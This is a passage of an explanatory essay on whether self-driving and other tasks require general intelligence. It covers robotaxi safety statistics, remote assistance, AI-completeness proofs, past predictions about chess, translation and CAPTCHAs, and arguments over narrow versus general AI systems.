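Makers can shrink the operational design domain as well as widen it. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (Tucson.com, 2026). NHTSA's data, however, contained no Waymo incident at freeway roadworks in Phoenix. The cars began to return to freeways at the end of July, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Human drivers who are bad at roadworks mostly have to drive through them anyway, but Waymo could keep its cars off freeways while its engineers worked on the software.

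### How well the restricted version works

Alphabet's Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In early September 2026 it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), bringing its total to 14 American cities. Las Vegas became the 15th. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Clubic, 2026) reports a fleet of more than 4,000 cars, and *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the company was selling over 500,000 rides a week. California alone had 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, an increase that Hubbard puts at 50% over a year earlier.

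This growth came city by city and took a good deal of human preparation. In July, Waymo announced that its cars would soon drive in four new cities without a specialist behind the wheel, at first only for employees. In Houston, Waymo served invited riders in February and opened to anyone with the app in August.

The main evidence on safety comes from Waymo itself, which compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with those of human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

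| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo takes the human figures from police reports and local mileage, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly three-quarters. The biggest improvement is at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes between vehicles over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 15. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88, perhaps because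 even a well-driven car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

This comparison has gaps. According to an earlier edition of Waymo's page, its service cities had no significant snow, and the comparison couldn't match for time of day, which matters because late-night driving is usually more dangerous. Critics cited by Infobae object that an average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, so the figures could mainly reflect how well automatic emergency braking works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest generation of cars. Newer cars therefore don't seem to explain much of the gap, though Waymo took part in that study too.

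IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller but still substantial advantage. Its researchers counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 that companies reported from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driverless, over about 50 million miles. This is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

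Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. That figure and the 35% figure measure different outcomes over different years, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the streets its cars use. There is good evidence that the cars crash less, but how much less depends a lot on which outcomes are counted. The advantage has also persisted as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of how crash types differ between automated and human driving, notes that earlier research found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles.

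Nobody can make the same comparison for Tesla because Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Tesla launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025, and its two-seat Cybercab began carrying the public there in September 2026. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in two months, which could be a good or bad record depending on how far the cars drove. According to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026), only four of these involved cars without a driver, all at under 5 mph and without injuries. The other four happened in test cars with a supervising driver, including one at 53 mph on a highway in Philadelphia.

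### Where people still fill the gaps

When a Waymo car's software can't determine what to do, it can request help from a person. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. These agents advise the car but don't steer it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a team in the United States that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies, describes remote workers across the industry as mostly supplying approvals and clarifications when the software has trouble interpreting a road.

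Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's figures from the California regulator. That is 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If the whole fleet called for help at that rate in February, when it was driving four million miles a week, the 70 agents would have had fewer than two calls an hour each. The figures don't separate calls the car needed to make from those it made as a precaution, so we can't tell from them how far it would have got alone.

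Tesla gives its remote workers more control than Waymo does. They occasionally drive the cars at up to 10 mph, whereas Waymo's can only prompt a car to move at 2 mph, according to TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). Remote driving doesn't always help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* (2026) describes one remote operator who took over a Tesla, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence, and another who drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

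People also fill gaps by changing the software after something has gone wrong. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software had let them run into chains, gates and similar barriers. That December it filed another recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, which American drivers have to wait for while children get on and off. A human driver might learn this from a single fine or a bus driver's complaint, whereas Waymo's engineers had to work out the problem and write a fix, though the whole fleet could then receive it at once.

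The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed a different weakness. Remote help works well for one car, but much less well when the same event leaves hundreds needing it. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The software already treated a dead signal as a four-way stop, and the cars got through thousands of dark junctions this way. But they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at the same time that the answers came late.

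### Does driving anywhere require AGI?

The forum post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* argues that unrestricted driving may be as hard as building general intelligence. According to the post, existing systems can plan a route, stay in lane and avoid obstacles, but on unrestricted roads a car also has to predict how people will behave towards it and each other, and some of them will be hostile. They might box the car in, throw paint at its cameras, or dress up as road workers to steal its cargo. The car may also encounter sinkholes, landslides and crumbling road edges. The post suggests that a car that merely follows its rules would protect itself much worse than a person would.

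Ordinary driving also involves guessing what somebody meant. A driver who finds a row of cones across half a lane has to decide whether the road is closed or someone forgot to collect them. A poster for yesterday's street fair could be the clue that they were forgotten. Listing everything a driver might need to know is hard, because almost any fact about human life could matter on some drive. This seems to be the best reason to think that driving needs general intelligence.

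But the car doesn't need a different response for every situation. A mattress, a dead deer and a fallen road sign have little in common, but the right response to all three is to go round them or stop. A car that has no information about street fairs can still edge past the cones, take another street or request help. The car's knowledge only has to guide steering, braking and acceleration, and rough knowledge is often enough to choose between them.

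A human would also fail in some of the examples. A driver boxed in by two lorries has no clever way out and will probably stop and call the police. The fake road worker is a better example, because a suspicious person might notice that the van has no markings. But the car could still keep its doors locked and contact its operator without understanding theft very well.

But stopping is dangerous on a fast road and worse on a railway crossing, and a stopped car can block an ambulance. A car that calls a person for help is relying on that person's general intelligence, so a taxi that needs human advice every 200 miles doesn't show that a car could drive everywhere without such advice. The spread of Waymo's service supports only the weaker claim that restricted driving doesn't need AGI.

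The post ends with the question of whether better driving in normal traffic could make up for worse driving in extreme situations. For crash rates, simple arithmetic suggests that it easily could. Suppose that extreme situations make up 0.1% of miles, that human drivers crash equally often per mile in normal and extreme situations, and that the car has 80% fewer crashes than humans in normal traffic but ten times as many in extreme situations. Its overall crash rate relative to humans is 0.999 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.21, or 79% fewer crashes. The car would have to crash about 800 times as often as humans in extreme situations for its overall rate to match theirs.

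A good average safety record could still hide serious problems. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that aggregate safety figures can work as publicity that plays down rare cases and embarrassing traffic jams. A car could also avoid crashes by refusing half its journeys, but then it would not be able to drive everywhere. So the arithmetic shows that a car with narrow AI could be safer than human drivers overall, but not that it could reach Level 5.

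In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called driving "a lower bound on human level intelligence". He reasoned that an AGI with human abilities ought to be able to drive, so if driverless cars are decades away, AGI must be at least as far off. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project, was talking of 30 to 50 years before driverless cars were fully part of the roads, and Brooks used this to argue that popular forecasts of AGI were much too early. He was not arguing that cars need AGI, though people sometimes cite him in support of that view.

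In the same post, Brooks wrote that a self-driving car does not need general human-level intelligence. When a reader took him to mean that self-driving cars had to wait for AGI, he replied that he hadn't said that. He told another reader that he wasn't sure whether true Level 5 needed full AGI. He argues only that an AGI would be able to drive, and even that depends on how AGI is defined. On Morris and colleagues' grid, for instance, a system could qualify as AGI without being able to drive.

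Brooks also expected the early services to run in limited areas where confused vehicles could "simply stop in their tracks", which describes well what followed. Some of Urmson's remarks had implied that there would be tens of thousands of driverless cars by 2021. Brooks was right that there would not be, since Waymo had only about 4,000 in 2026.

A Level 5 car would need what Chollet calls broad generalisation, but it wouldn't have to learn other trades. It wouldn't have to learn new kinds of driving problem by itself either, because the SAE scale doesn't stop engineers from updating its software every week. If a country changed its road signs and the maker sent out new software beforehand, the car could remain Level 5 without adapting itself. It would still be narrow by Goertzel's test of who does the reconfiguring. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, so it's possible that every attempt will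 fail until its makers have something close to AGI. But the argument from strange situations shows only that a driver needs some knowledge of many things, not that it must be able to do many things.

### Driving as a preview of AGI

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work on Tesla's driving software, found discussions of AGI too abstract and wanted a concrete precedent. In *Self-driving as a case study for AGI* (2024), he calls driving "a very good early case study of the societal dynamics of increasing automation". His comparison is about what happens to a society as machines take over a kind of work, so it doesn't require driving to be an AGI-level task.

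The history of robotaxis gives this some support. Driverless cars have arrived gradually, in some cities years before others, and have created work for remote assistants while taking over the work of drivers. Karpathy has since said that self-driving is far from finished, because he will consider it finished only when it is so widespread that people no longer need driving licences. The comparison is weaker on speed, because a taxi company has to buy cars, find depots and get permission for each new area, whereas a company with a better language model can offer it to millions of people on the same day. AGI that worked through computers could therefore spread much faster than robotaxis have.

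### Is a car built on a general model still narrow?

Large general-purpose models have started to supply some of the background knowledge that ordinary driving software lacks. In late 2025 Waymo described a driving model with two parts. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The slower part is a vision-language model, which handles images and text together, and is used for scenes that need interpretation. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's general-purpose Gemini models and then trained it further on driving data. If a vehicle is burning ahead, for example, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but general knowledge about fires gives a reason to choose another route.

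Nvidia's Alpamayo models, released in 2025 and 2026, are similar. They take in video and produce a planned path together with a written explanation, such as that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian may step out. Nvidia offers them mainly so that car makers can use their outputs to train smaller models that are fast enough to run in a vehicle. The explanations could help engineers find mistakes, but a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the network produced the path for that reason.

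These models weaken the argument that driving requires general intelligence because there is no end to what a driver might need to know. Engineers no longer have to anticipate burning vehicles, street fairs and fake road workers one at a time, because a model trained on much of the Internet has descriptions of all of them in its training data. The model may still get them wrong, and it may be too slow when a child runs into the road, which is a reason to keep the fast part of the system.

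A car with such a model inside is still narrow if its only output is a path along the road. The larger model may have been able to draft a contract, but the smaller one that learned from it doesn't need that ability and will probably lose most of it. Someone would still have to rebuild or retrain the car for a different job. The answer would be less clear if the maker left the full language model running and let passengers use it. The vehicle as a whole could then both drive and draft contracts, though its skill at drafting wouldn't improve its driving.

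If the first Level 5 car uses a very general model, it will show that such a model can drive anywhere. People will probably say that driving needed AGI after all, but showing that would also require ruling out narrower designs, including small models trained from a larger one to retain only what they need about roads.

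## Can a task be shown to require a general system?

The claim that a task requires AGI means that no narrow system could ever do it well enough. One working narrow system would refute the claim, but failed ones support it only weakly, because every team that tried might have missed the same method. People can also protect the claim by changing the task. If the standard for "translation" keeps rising, from conveying the gist of a news report to producing a poem that still moves its readers, no narrow translator will ever refute the claim. Anyone who makes such a claim should therefore say in advance which cases count and how well a system must perform.

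One way to show that a task requires a general system would be to prove that no narrow method can do it. The proof would have to be mathematical, but "narrow" has no mathematical definition. *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft of one side of a debate book, says that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computers, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. Proving that a task needs AGI would be harder still, because an AGI is also a program, and the proof would have to rule out every narrow program without ruling out the general ones.

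Another way is to show that the task includes all the other tasks, so any system that can do it would already be general. Researchers have tried this under the name AI-completeness.

### Problems that contain other problems

The idea comes from complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem takes grow with its size. Suppose a salesman wants to know whether he can visit every town on a list in under 500 miles. Anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, but finding one may mean trying an enormous number of routes. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems like this, for which a program can check a solution in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows whether programs can always find the solutions that fast. For the hardest of these problems, the known exact methods usually take exponential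 time. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) gives the example of a program that runs for 2 to the power of n hours, which is about 43 days when n is 10 and almost 120 years when n is 20.

A *reduction* is a fast method for turning one problem into another. Say a host wants to find five guests who are all strangers to each other, but only has a program that finds five guests who all know each other. The host can swap "knows" and "doesn't know" for every pair on the guest list and run the program, and the five people it finds will be strangers. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems were NP-complete. Reductions are exact enough for software to test. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) describes a library of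 265 reduction rules, covering 190 types of problem, that a small team built with AI agents in about three months.

Fanya Montalvo, a computer scientist, coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". It describes a problem that people believe to be as hard as building general intelligence. Most uses of the term have involved no reductions. According to the Alignment Forum's *AI Complete*, people usually use it just to convey what kind of difficulty a problem has. Problems called AI-complete in print include foreign policy, dreaming and managing changes to biomedical ontologies, which are structured vocabularies for medical data.

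### Counting calls to a human helper

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, made the idea more exact by defining a machine that runs like an ordinary program but can pause to send a question to a human helper. They measure a problem's complexity as a pair, the human's work and the machine's work, each depending on the problem's size. In the simplest version, the helper answers instantly and correctly. In other versions, the helper may take time, be right only with some probability, or do better when paid.

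One of their examples is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Šekrst reports these costs, where O(1) is a fixed amount of work, O(n) grows in proportion to n, and O(n²) grows with its square:

| Problem | Human's work | Machine's work |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising text of length n | O(1) | Polynomial |
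| Turing test of n sentences, helper remembers the conversation | O(n) | O(n) |
| The same, but the machine must resend the conversation each time | O(n) | O(n²) |
| The same, also counting the helper's reading time | O(n²) | O(n²) |

For text recognition, the helper could name each letter shape once and leave the machine to match the rest, however long the book is. In the Turing test, the helper has to answer every sentence, and the machine does little more than pass messages back and forth. If the helper has no memory, the machine must resend the conversation so far each time, so a conversation of 100 sentences means sending 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 sentences.

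A pair like this shows how much human help is enough when the machine uses a particular method, but not that less help would fail. A language model can now hold a long conversation with no human helper, so the human's share of that work is much smaller than the table suggests. Measuring help this way is still useful because it shows how much of a task remains with people, whereas "AI-complete" is a yes-or-no label. For example, a robotaxi that calls for remote help at a steady rate per mile needs human work in proportion to the distance it drives.

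More recent work has started to treat AI as the helper. Jie Wang's *Computing with Stochastic Oracles in AI-Augmented Computation* (2026) models an ordinary program that consults a helper whose answers vary randomly, with probabilities that depend on the context.

### The Turing test as the reference problem

Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), goes further and tries to prove that particular problems are AI-complete. He imagines a "Human Oracle" that takes in and returns text and can do anything any human mind can do. An AI problem is any problem this oracle can solve. Such a problem is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can turn every other AI problem into it. A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it.

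Yampolskiy then proves that the Turing test is AI-complete. People can pass it, so it is an AI problem, and the judge can type in any other AI problem as a question and get the solution as the reply. The same method extends to other tasks. A system that answered questions as well as a person could take the test, provided it could use what had come up earlier in the conversation. A system that understood speech could take it if ordinary text-to-speech software read the written questions aloud. A system that could write any program could be asked for one that replies to the judge as an average person would. Yampolskiy classes programming as AI-hard because some programming assignments may be beyond every human.

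To show that a task needs a general system, one has to find a way of passing arbitrary other tasks through it. Chess fails this test because a position can't carry enough information. There are about 10 to the power of 44 legal positions, so each can encode roughly 150 bits, or about 19 typed characters. One could pass a legal question to a self-driving car by holding up a sign saying "brake if this contract is valid", but a good driver would ignore the sign. Brooks's remark that an AGI ought to be able to drive is the converse of what an AI-completeness proof would have to show, which is that a driving system could be used to do everything else.

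The Turing test proof is valid given its definitions, but its conclusion depends mostly on them. It assumes that the judge can ask anything for as long as they like. Real contests have been much shorter, and simple programs have done well in them. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot with a long list of canned answers, which won the Loebner Prize for human-like conversation three times between 2000 and 2004. Eugene Goostman, a program posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English, convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. So a narrow program can succeed at a restricted version of an AI-complete problem.

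Another assumption is that passing the test means solving whatever the judge asks. But the oracle has the combined abilities of all humans, while a machine only has to pass for one person. Most people asked to prove a difficult theorem would say they couldn't, and Turing expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose. A machine could therefore pass as an ordinary adult without being able to solve most of the problems it can solve according to the proof. The proof works only if the judge expects the best answer any human could give.

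The proof also covers only problems that can be put into text, which excludes physical tasks such as greasing a car. Within these limits, it shows that a system that could answer any question as well as the best human would be general, at least in text, because that one task includes all the others.

A task can also be much easier in practice than its hardest version. Šekrst notes that people find very good routes in the travelling salesman problem, sometimes better than those from well-known approximate computer methods, although the general problem is NP-complete. People aren't solving the general problem, and a delivery firm doesn't need them to, because a route that is 2% too long is still useful. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that if people could solve every NP-complete problem efficiently, they should also be able to factor enormous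 numbers.

A recent attempt at an impossibility proof failed because of this difference. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that no computer could feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) found that they had proved this only for data with almost any pattern at all, while human behaviour is highly structured. The same reasoning would also mean that no computer could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, which computers have done for years. A later survey of arguments about what language models cannot do, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), concludes that even the arguments that can be stated mathematically are far from proof.

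Anyone trying to prove that no narrow system could run a power grid would face the same difficulty. They would have to describe the situations that arise on real power grids and show that these are too hard for any narrow system. Showing that someone could invent a power grid that is too hard would not be enough.

### Four earlier predictions

There are no proofs that a task needs general intelligence, so people have mostly relied on intuition to predict which tasks do. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

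In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that such programs would be generally intelligent and might get bored of chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion 18 years later by examining about 200 million positions a second. This is the clearest of the four cases because the program was completely narrow and fully met the standard.

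The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that "pen" must mean a playpen because a toy box wouldn't fit inside a writing pen. A machine would need the same knowledge. Since any fact might matter in some sentence, it would need something like a universal encyclopedia, which he thought was impossible. Later writers called translation AI-complete for much the same reason. An unsigned blog post, *AI-complete* (2009), adds that to translate some metaphors a machine may need to understand how an ocean makes people feel.

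Such arguments describe how a person translates, but narrow systems can translate differently. A translation program trained on millions of sentence pairs can often choose the right word from the words around it, without a separate store of facts about the size of pens. By the late 2010s such programs were good enough for hundreds of millions of people to use, although they could only translate. But Bar-Hillel's claim was about *high-quality* translation. Microsoft researchers announced in 2018 that their system had matched professional translators on Chinese news, but professionals preferred the human translations when Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked them to compare whole documents instead of single sentences. General language models have since caught up with the specialised systems, and in the 2024 round of WMT, an annual translation contest, they were among the best for most pairs of languages.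 So useful translation doesn't require general intelligence, but the systems that come closest to Bar-Hillel's standard are broad.

Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed Winograd schemas, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, as an alternative to the Turing test that a machine couldn't pass with canned answers. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", a reader has to work out what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque's group thought a machine would need common sense to get these right. At a contest in 2016, the best program scored 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Three years later, researchers reached about 90% by further training a language model, already trained on a broad range of text, on thousands of similar puzzles.

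That solver is hard to classify as narrow or general. Its job was narrow, but most of its ability came from broad training, and the purpose-built programs had done barely better than guessing. GPT-3, which had many other uses, did nearly as well in 2020 without the special training. As with driving, a task may require broad knowledge without requiring a broad range of abilities. The result also made many researchers doubt that the puzzles had tested common sense, since a model could sometimes pick the answer based on which words usually occur together.

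CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, depended on tasks that people could do and computers couldn't. Luis von Ahn and colleagues defined such tasks in 2003. According to Yampolskiy's summary, a problem is hard for a given success rate and time limit if no current program achieves both and the AI community agrees that it would be hard to find one that did. This makes hardness a matter of expert opinion at a given date. The definition suited their purpose because they thought that breaking a CAPTCHA would at least mean progress on a useful AI problem.

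Narrow systems were enough to break CAPTCHAs. Google researchers reported in 2014 that a neural network for reading house numbers could solve 99.8% of the hardest distorted-text puzzles in reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service. Websites switched to asking users which squares of a picture contained traffic lights or buses. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich retrained an ordinary object-recognition network on such pictures and reported a 100% success rate. General models that accept images can now solve many of these puzzles too.

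These cases are good reason to distrust the intuition that a task needs general intelligence, but they don't show how often that intuition is wrong. People remember the predictions about tasks that computers went on to do, but other tasks, such as conducting foreign policy, have not been automated. The growing success of broad models also makes future cases harder to interpret. If only a general model can do some task, that might be because the task needs generality, or because nobody built a specialized system when a general model was already available.

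### The AI effect

Some AI researchers think critics have repeatedly changed the standard for intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good draughts, critics would answer "that's not thinking". People call this the AI effect. If critics reclassify each success as something that never needed intelligence, no success can count as evidence of intelligence.

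It can be reasonable to decide that a task doesn't require general intelligence after a machine has done it. When Deep Blue won, people who had thought that only a general intelligence could play such good chess had to accept either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that chess didn't require general intelligence. They were right to accept the second, because Deep Blue couldn't play draughts. There is a real problem, though, when critics refuse to say what would satisfy them.

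Chollet defends the critics by arguing more broadly that the AI effect comes from confusing the process of intelligence with its products. Researchers show intelligence when they build a chess program, and the program is a product of that intelligence. People confuse the two because a person's skill at chess, unlike a program's, is evidence of a general ability to learn. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

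The same mistake appears in one of the best-known definitions of AI, which Chollet quotes. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as making machines do things "that would require intelligence if done by humans". The words "if done by humans" matter because a task can require intelligence of humans but not of machines.

Chollet's argument is about what a machine's success at a task proves, so it doesn't quite show that every task has a narrow solution. Engineers might fail to find one, however much data they use. But the argument does explain why a general system's success at a task is poor evidence that the task required a general system. It also allows the same exception as AI-completeness. In an unrestricted Turing test, the judge could invent a card game and teach it to the candidate during the conversation, so the test would include learning new tasks. Chollet criticizes the Turing test because it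 relies on unreliable judges who have no clear definition of intelligence. Still, both arguments suggest that a task requires a general system when new tasks can keep arising within it.

For other purposes the distinction may not matter. Chollet says that performance on a task is the right measure when that task is all anyone wants from the system. For example, a city that wants safe driverless taxis doesn't need to know whether they could learn to do anything else.

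### Could many narrow systems do the work of a general one?

Even a job with many different parts might not need a general system if a specialist could do each part. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it Comprehensive AI Services. In his account, AI could be a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating, designing a circuit or checking another service's work, rather than one agent that can do everything and has its own goals. Developing AI is also a set of tasks, so one of the services could build new ones when people needed them. Drexler thought that such a collection could eventually do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent, and that it would be easier to control.

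Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons to expect specialists to win. One is the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search problems in 1997. For any two search methods A and B:

$$\sum_{f} P(r \mid f, m, A) = \sum_{f} P(r \mid f, m, B)$$

Here f is a problem, which assigns a result to every option a method could try. P is the probability that a method gets the sequence of results r in its first m tries on that problem, never trying the same option twice. The sum (Σ) gives every possible problem equal weight. By the theorem, the totals are equal for all methods, so no method does better than any other over all possible problems.

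For example, suppose there are three closed boxes and each may or may not contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. One person opens the boxes from left to right. Another starts in the middle and uses a clever rule to choose the next box. Over the eight arrangements, both find a coin in the first box half the time, and in the second box half the time, whatever they found in the first. But if coins always came in neighbouring pairs, a person who had found one coin would do better to look next to it.

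The real world is much more like the boxes with neighbouring pairs. Nearly all of the problems in the theorem's sum have no pattern, and nobody needs to solve them. Guerzhoy (2024) points out that although no learning method is best for an arbitrary problem, a good one exists for any particular computable problem. A method's built-in assumptions about patterns, its *inductive bias*, may suit the problems we care about. So the theorem rules out a system that beats all others at everything, which is how Goldfeder and colleagues first use it. It doesn't show that one system can't be excellent at both medicine and law, because those have a lot of structure in common. The theorem also applies to specialised systems, which do better only because somebody has chosen a problem that suits them.

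Their practical arguments are stronger. A system with limited computing power that trains on many tasks has less computing power for each. Training on several tasks can help when they have something in common, but when they don't, training on one can make the system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main example of specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which was accurate because its design and training were specific to that task. They doubt that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins as well as a specialist. If it did, they think it would have to be specialised internally, like the many current models that send each input to only some of their parts. That may be true, but such a model is still general in the sense that matters here, because it is one system that people can give a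 new task without rebuilding it.

General models have also overtaken some specialized ones. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Later that year Microsoft researchers got about 90% on the same questions from GPT-4, a general model, by improving only the instructions and examples they gave it. In 2024 OpenAI prepared a special version of its o1 model for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and added hand-designed strategies for choosing which answers to submit. Its next general model, o3, scored much higher on the same problems without those strategies.

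These comparisons don't isolate the effect of generality, because the general models were also newer or used more computing power. A specialist of the same size and age might have beaten them. But the comparisons show that a specialist's lead can be brief, and a company that expects a better general model next year may not think a specialist is worth building. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge, but they argue that a system will still gain from focusing on one subject. Their argument is more convincing for protein structures than for medical questions, because general models can learn far more about medicine than about protein structures from ordinary text.

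Joining specialists together creates problems of its own. Ten services can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950, and each pair that works together has to interpret messages the same way. Errors also build up. If ten services work in sequence, each is right 98% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, the final result is right only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). Goldfeder and colleagues use similar reasoning against language models, whose errors they say accumulate as the output gets longer, but it also applies to a chain of specialists. They do say that engineers would have to design the coordination between specialists. Eyal Amir, who developed the human-helper model with Shahaf, thought that AI researchers who worked on parts of a problem in isolation were missing the underlying difficulty, according to the University of Illinois profile *Eyal Amir*.

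Noticing that the task has changed is probably the hardest job to give to a narrow system. Suppose a delivery firm has one system that forecasts orders and another that plans routes between customers' front doors. Then customers begin to prefer collecting their parcels from lockers. The forecasts are still accurate and the routes are still short, but the firm is solving the wrong problem. A third narrow system could watch for unusual numbers and raise an alarm, but somebody would still have to work out what the alarm means, decide what the firm should do now, and find or build a system that can do it. At most firms a manager does this, so the firm as a whole has general intelligence, but a human supplies it.

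In Drexler's proposal, the service that builds other services could take over much of this work. If it could do so for any new task without an engineer's help, the collection would pass Goertzel's test of who does the reconfiguring, and it would be hard to deny that it was general. Drexler himself describes the collection as general in his subtitle, *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*. It doesn't rely on a single agent with its own goals, but it still needs some part that can handle tasks nobody planned for.

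## What do changing methods and conflicting values demand of a system?

The strict definition of AGI requires a system to replace its own rules of thumb during a task and to serve people whose values conflict. Neither condition is much use until someone can check it against a particular task and system.

### Who replaces the rule?

To cope with changing methods, a program must be able to replace its own rule when that rule stops working, without an engineer's help. Suppose a bakery's program decides how many loaves to bake by taking the sales from the same weekday last week and adding 10%. When too much bread goes stale, the program lowers the 10% to 8%, which changes a number but not the rule. Then a school opens next door and sales start to depend on term dates. No percentage will fix this, because the rule ignores the school calendar. An engineer could write a new rule that includes it.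 To do this by itself, the program would have to find that its errors fall in particular weeks, search for an explanation, write the new rule and use it the next morning.

One could check a real system by listing each time a rule stopped working in the past year, who wrote the replacement, and how badly things went in the meantime. If engineers wrote every replacement, the system has only been adjusting numbers, even if it did so cleverly.

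One complication is that a neural network consists of millions of adjustable numbers, and if the school calendar is among its inputs, it can go from ignoring term dates to relying on them just by changing those numbers. A program could also switch between twenty rules that engineers wrote in advance. Chollet distinguishes what is new to a system from what is also new to its developers. A bakery program that switches to a ready-made term-time rule is using its engineers' foresight, while one that comes up with a rule they never considered has done the adapting itself.

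*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a human has to change its behaviour from outside whenever a change in the setting calls for it. Goertzel's reconfiguration test is similar, but Kriuk's definition leaves out breadth. Kriuk calls a system flexible if people can configure it for many tasks, and adaptive if it configures itself. By these definitions, a large language model that needs somebody to write a new prompt for every job is flexible but narrow, while a program that solves only one family of equations but picks its own step sizes is adaptive.

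Kriuk also proposes an index of how adaptive a system S is over a range of tasks T:

$$\alpha(S,T) = \left(1 - \frac{h(S,T)}{h_{\max}(T)}\right)\rho(S,T)$$

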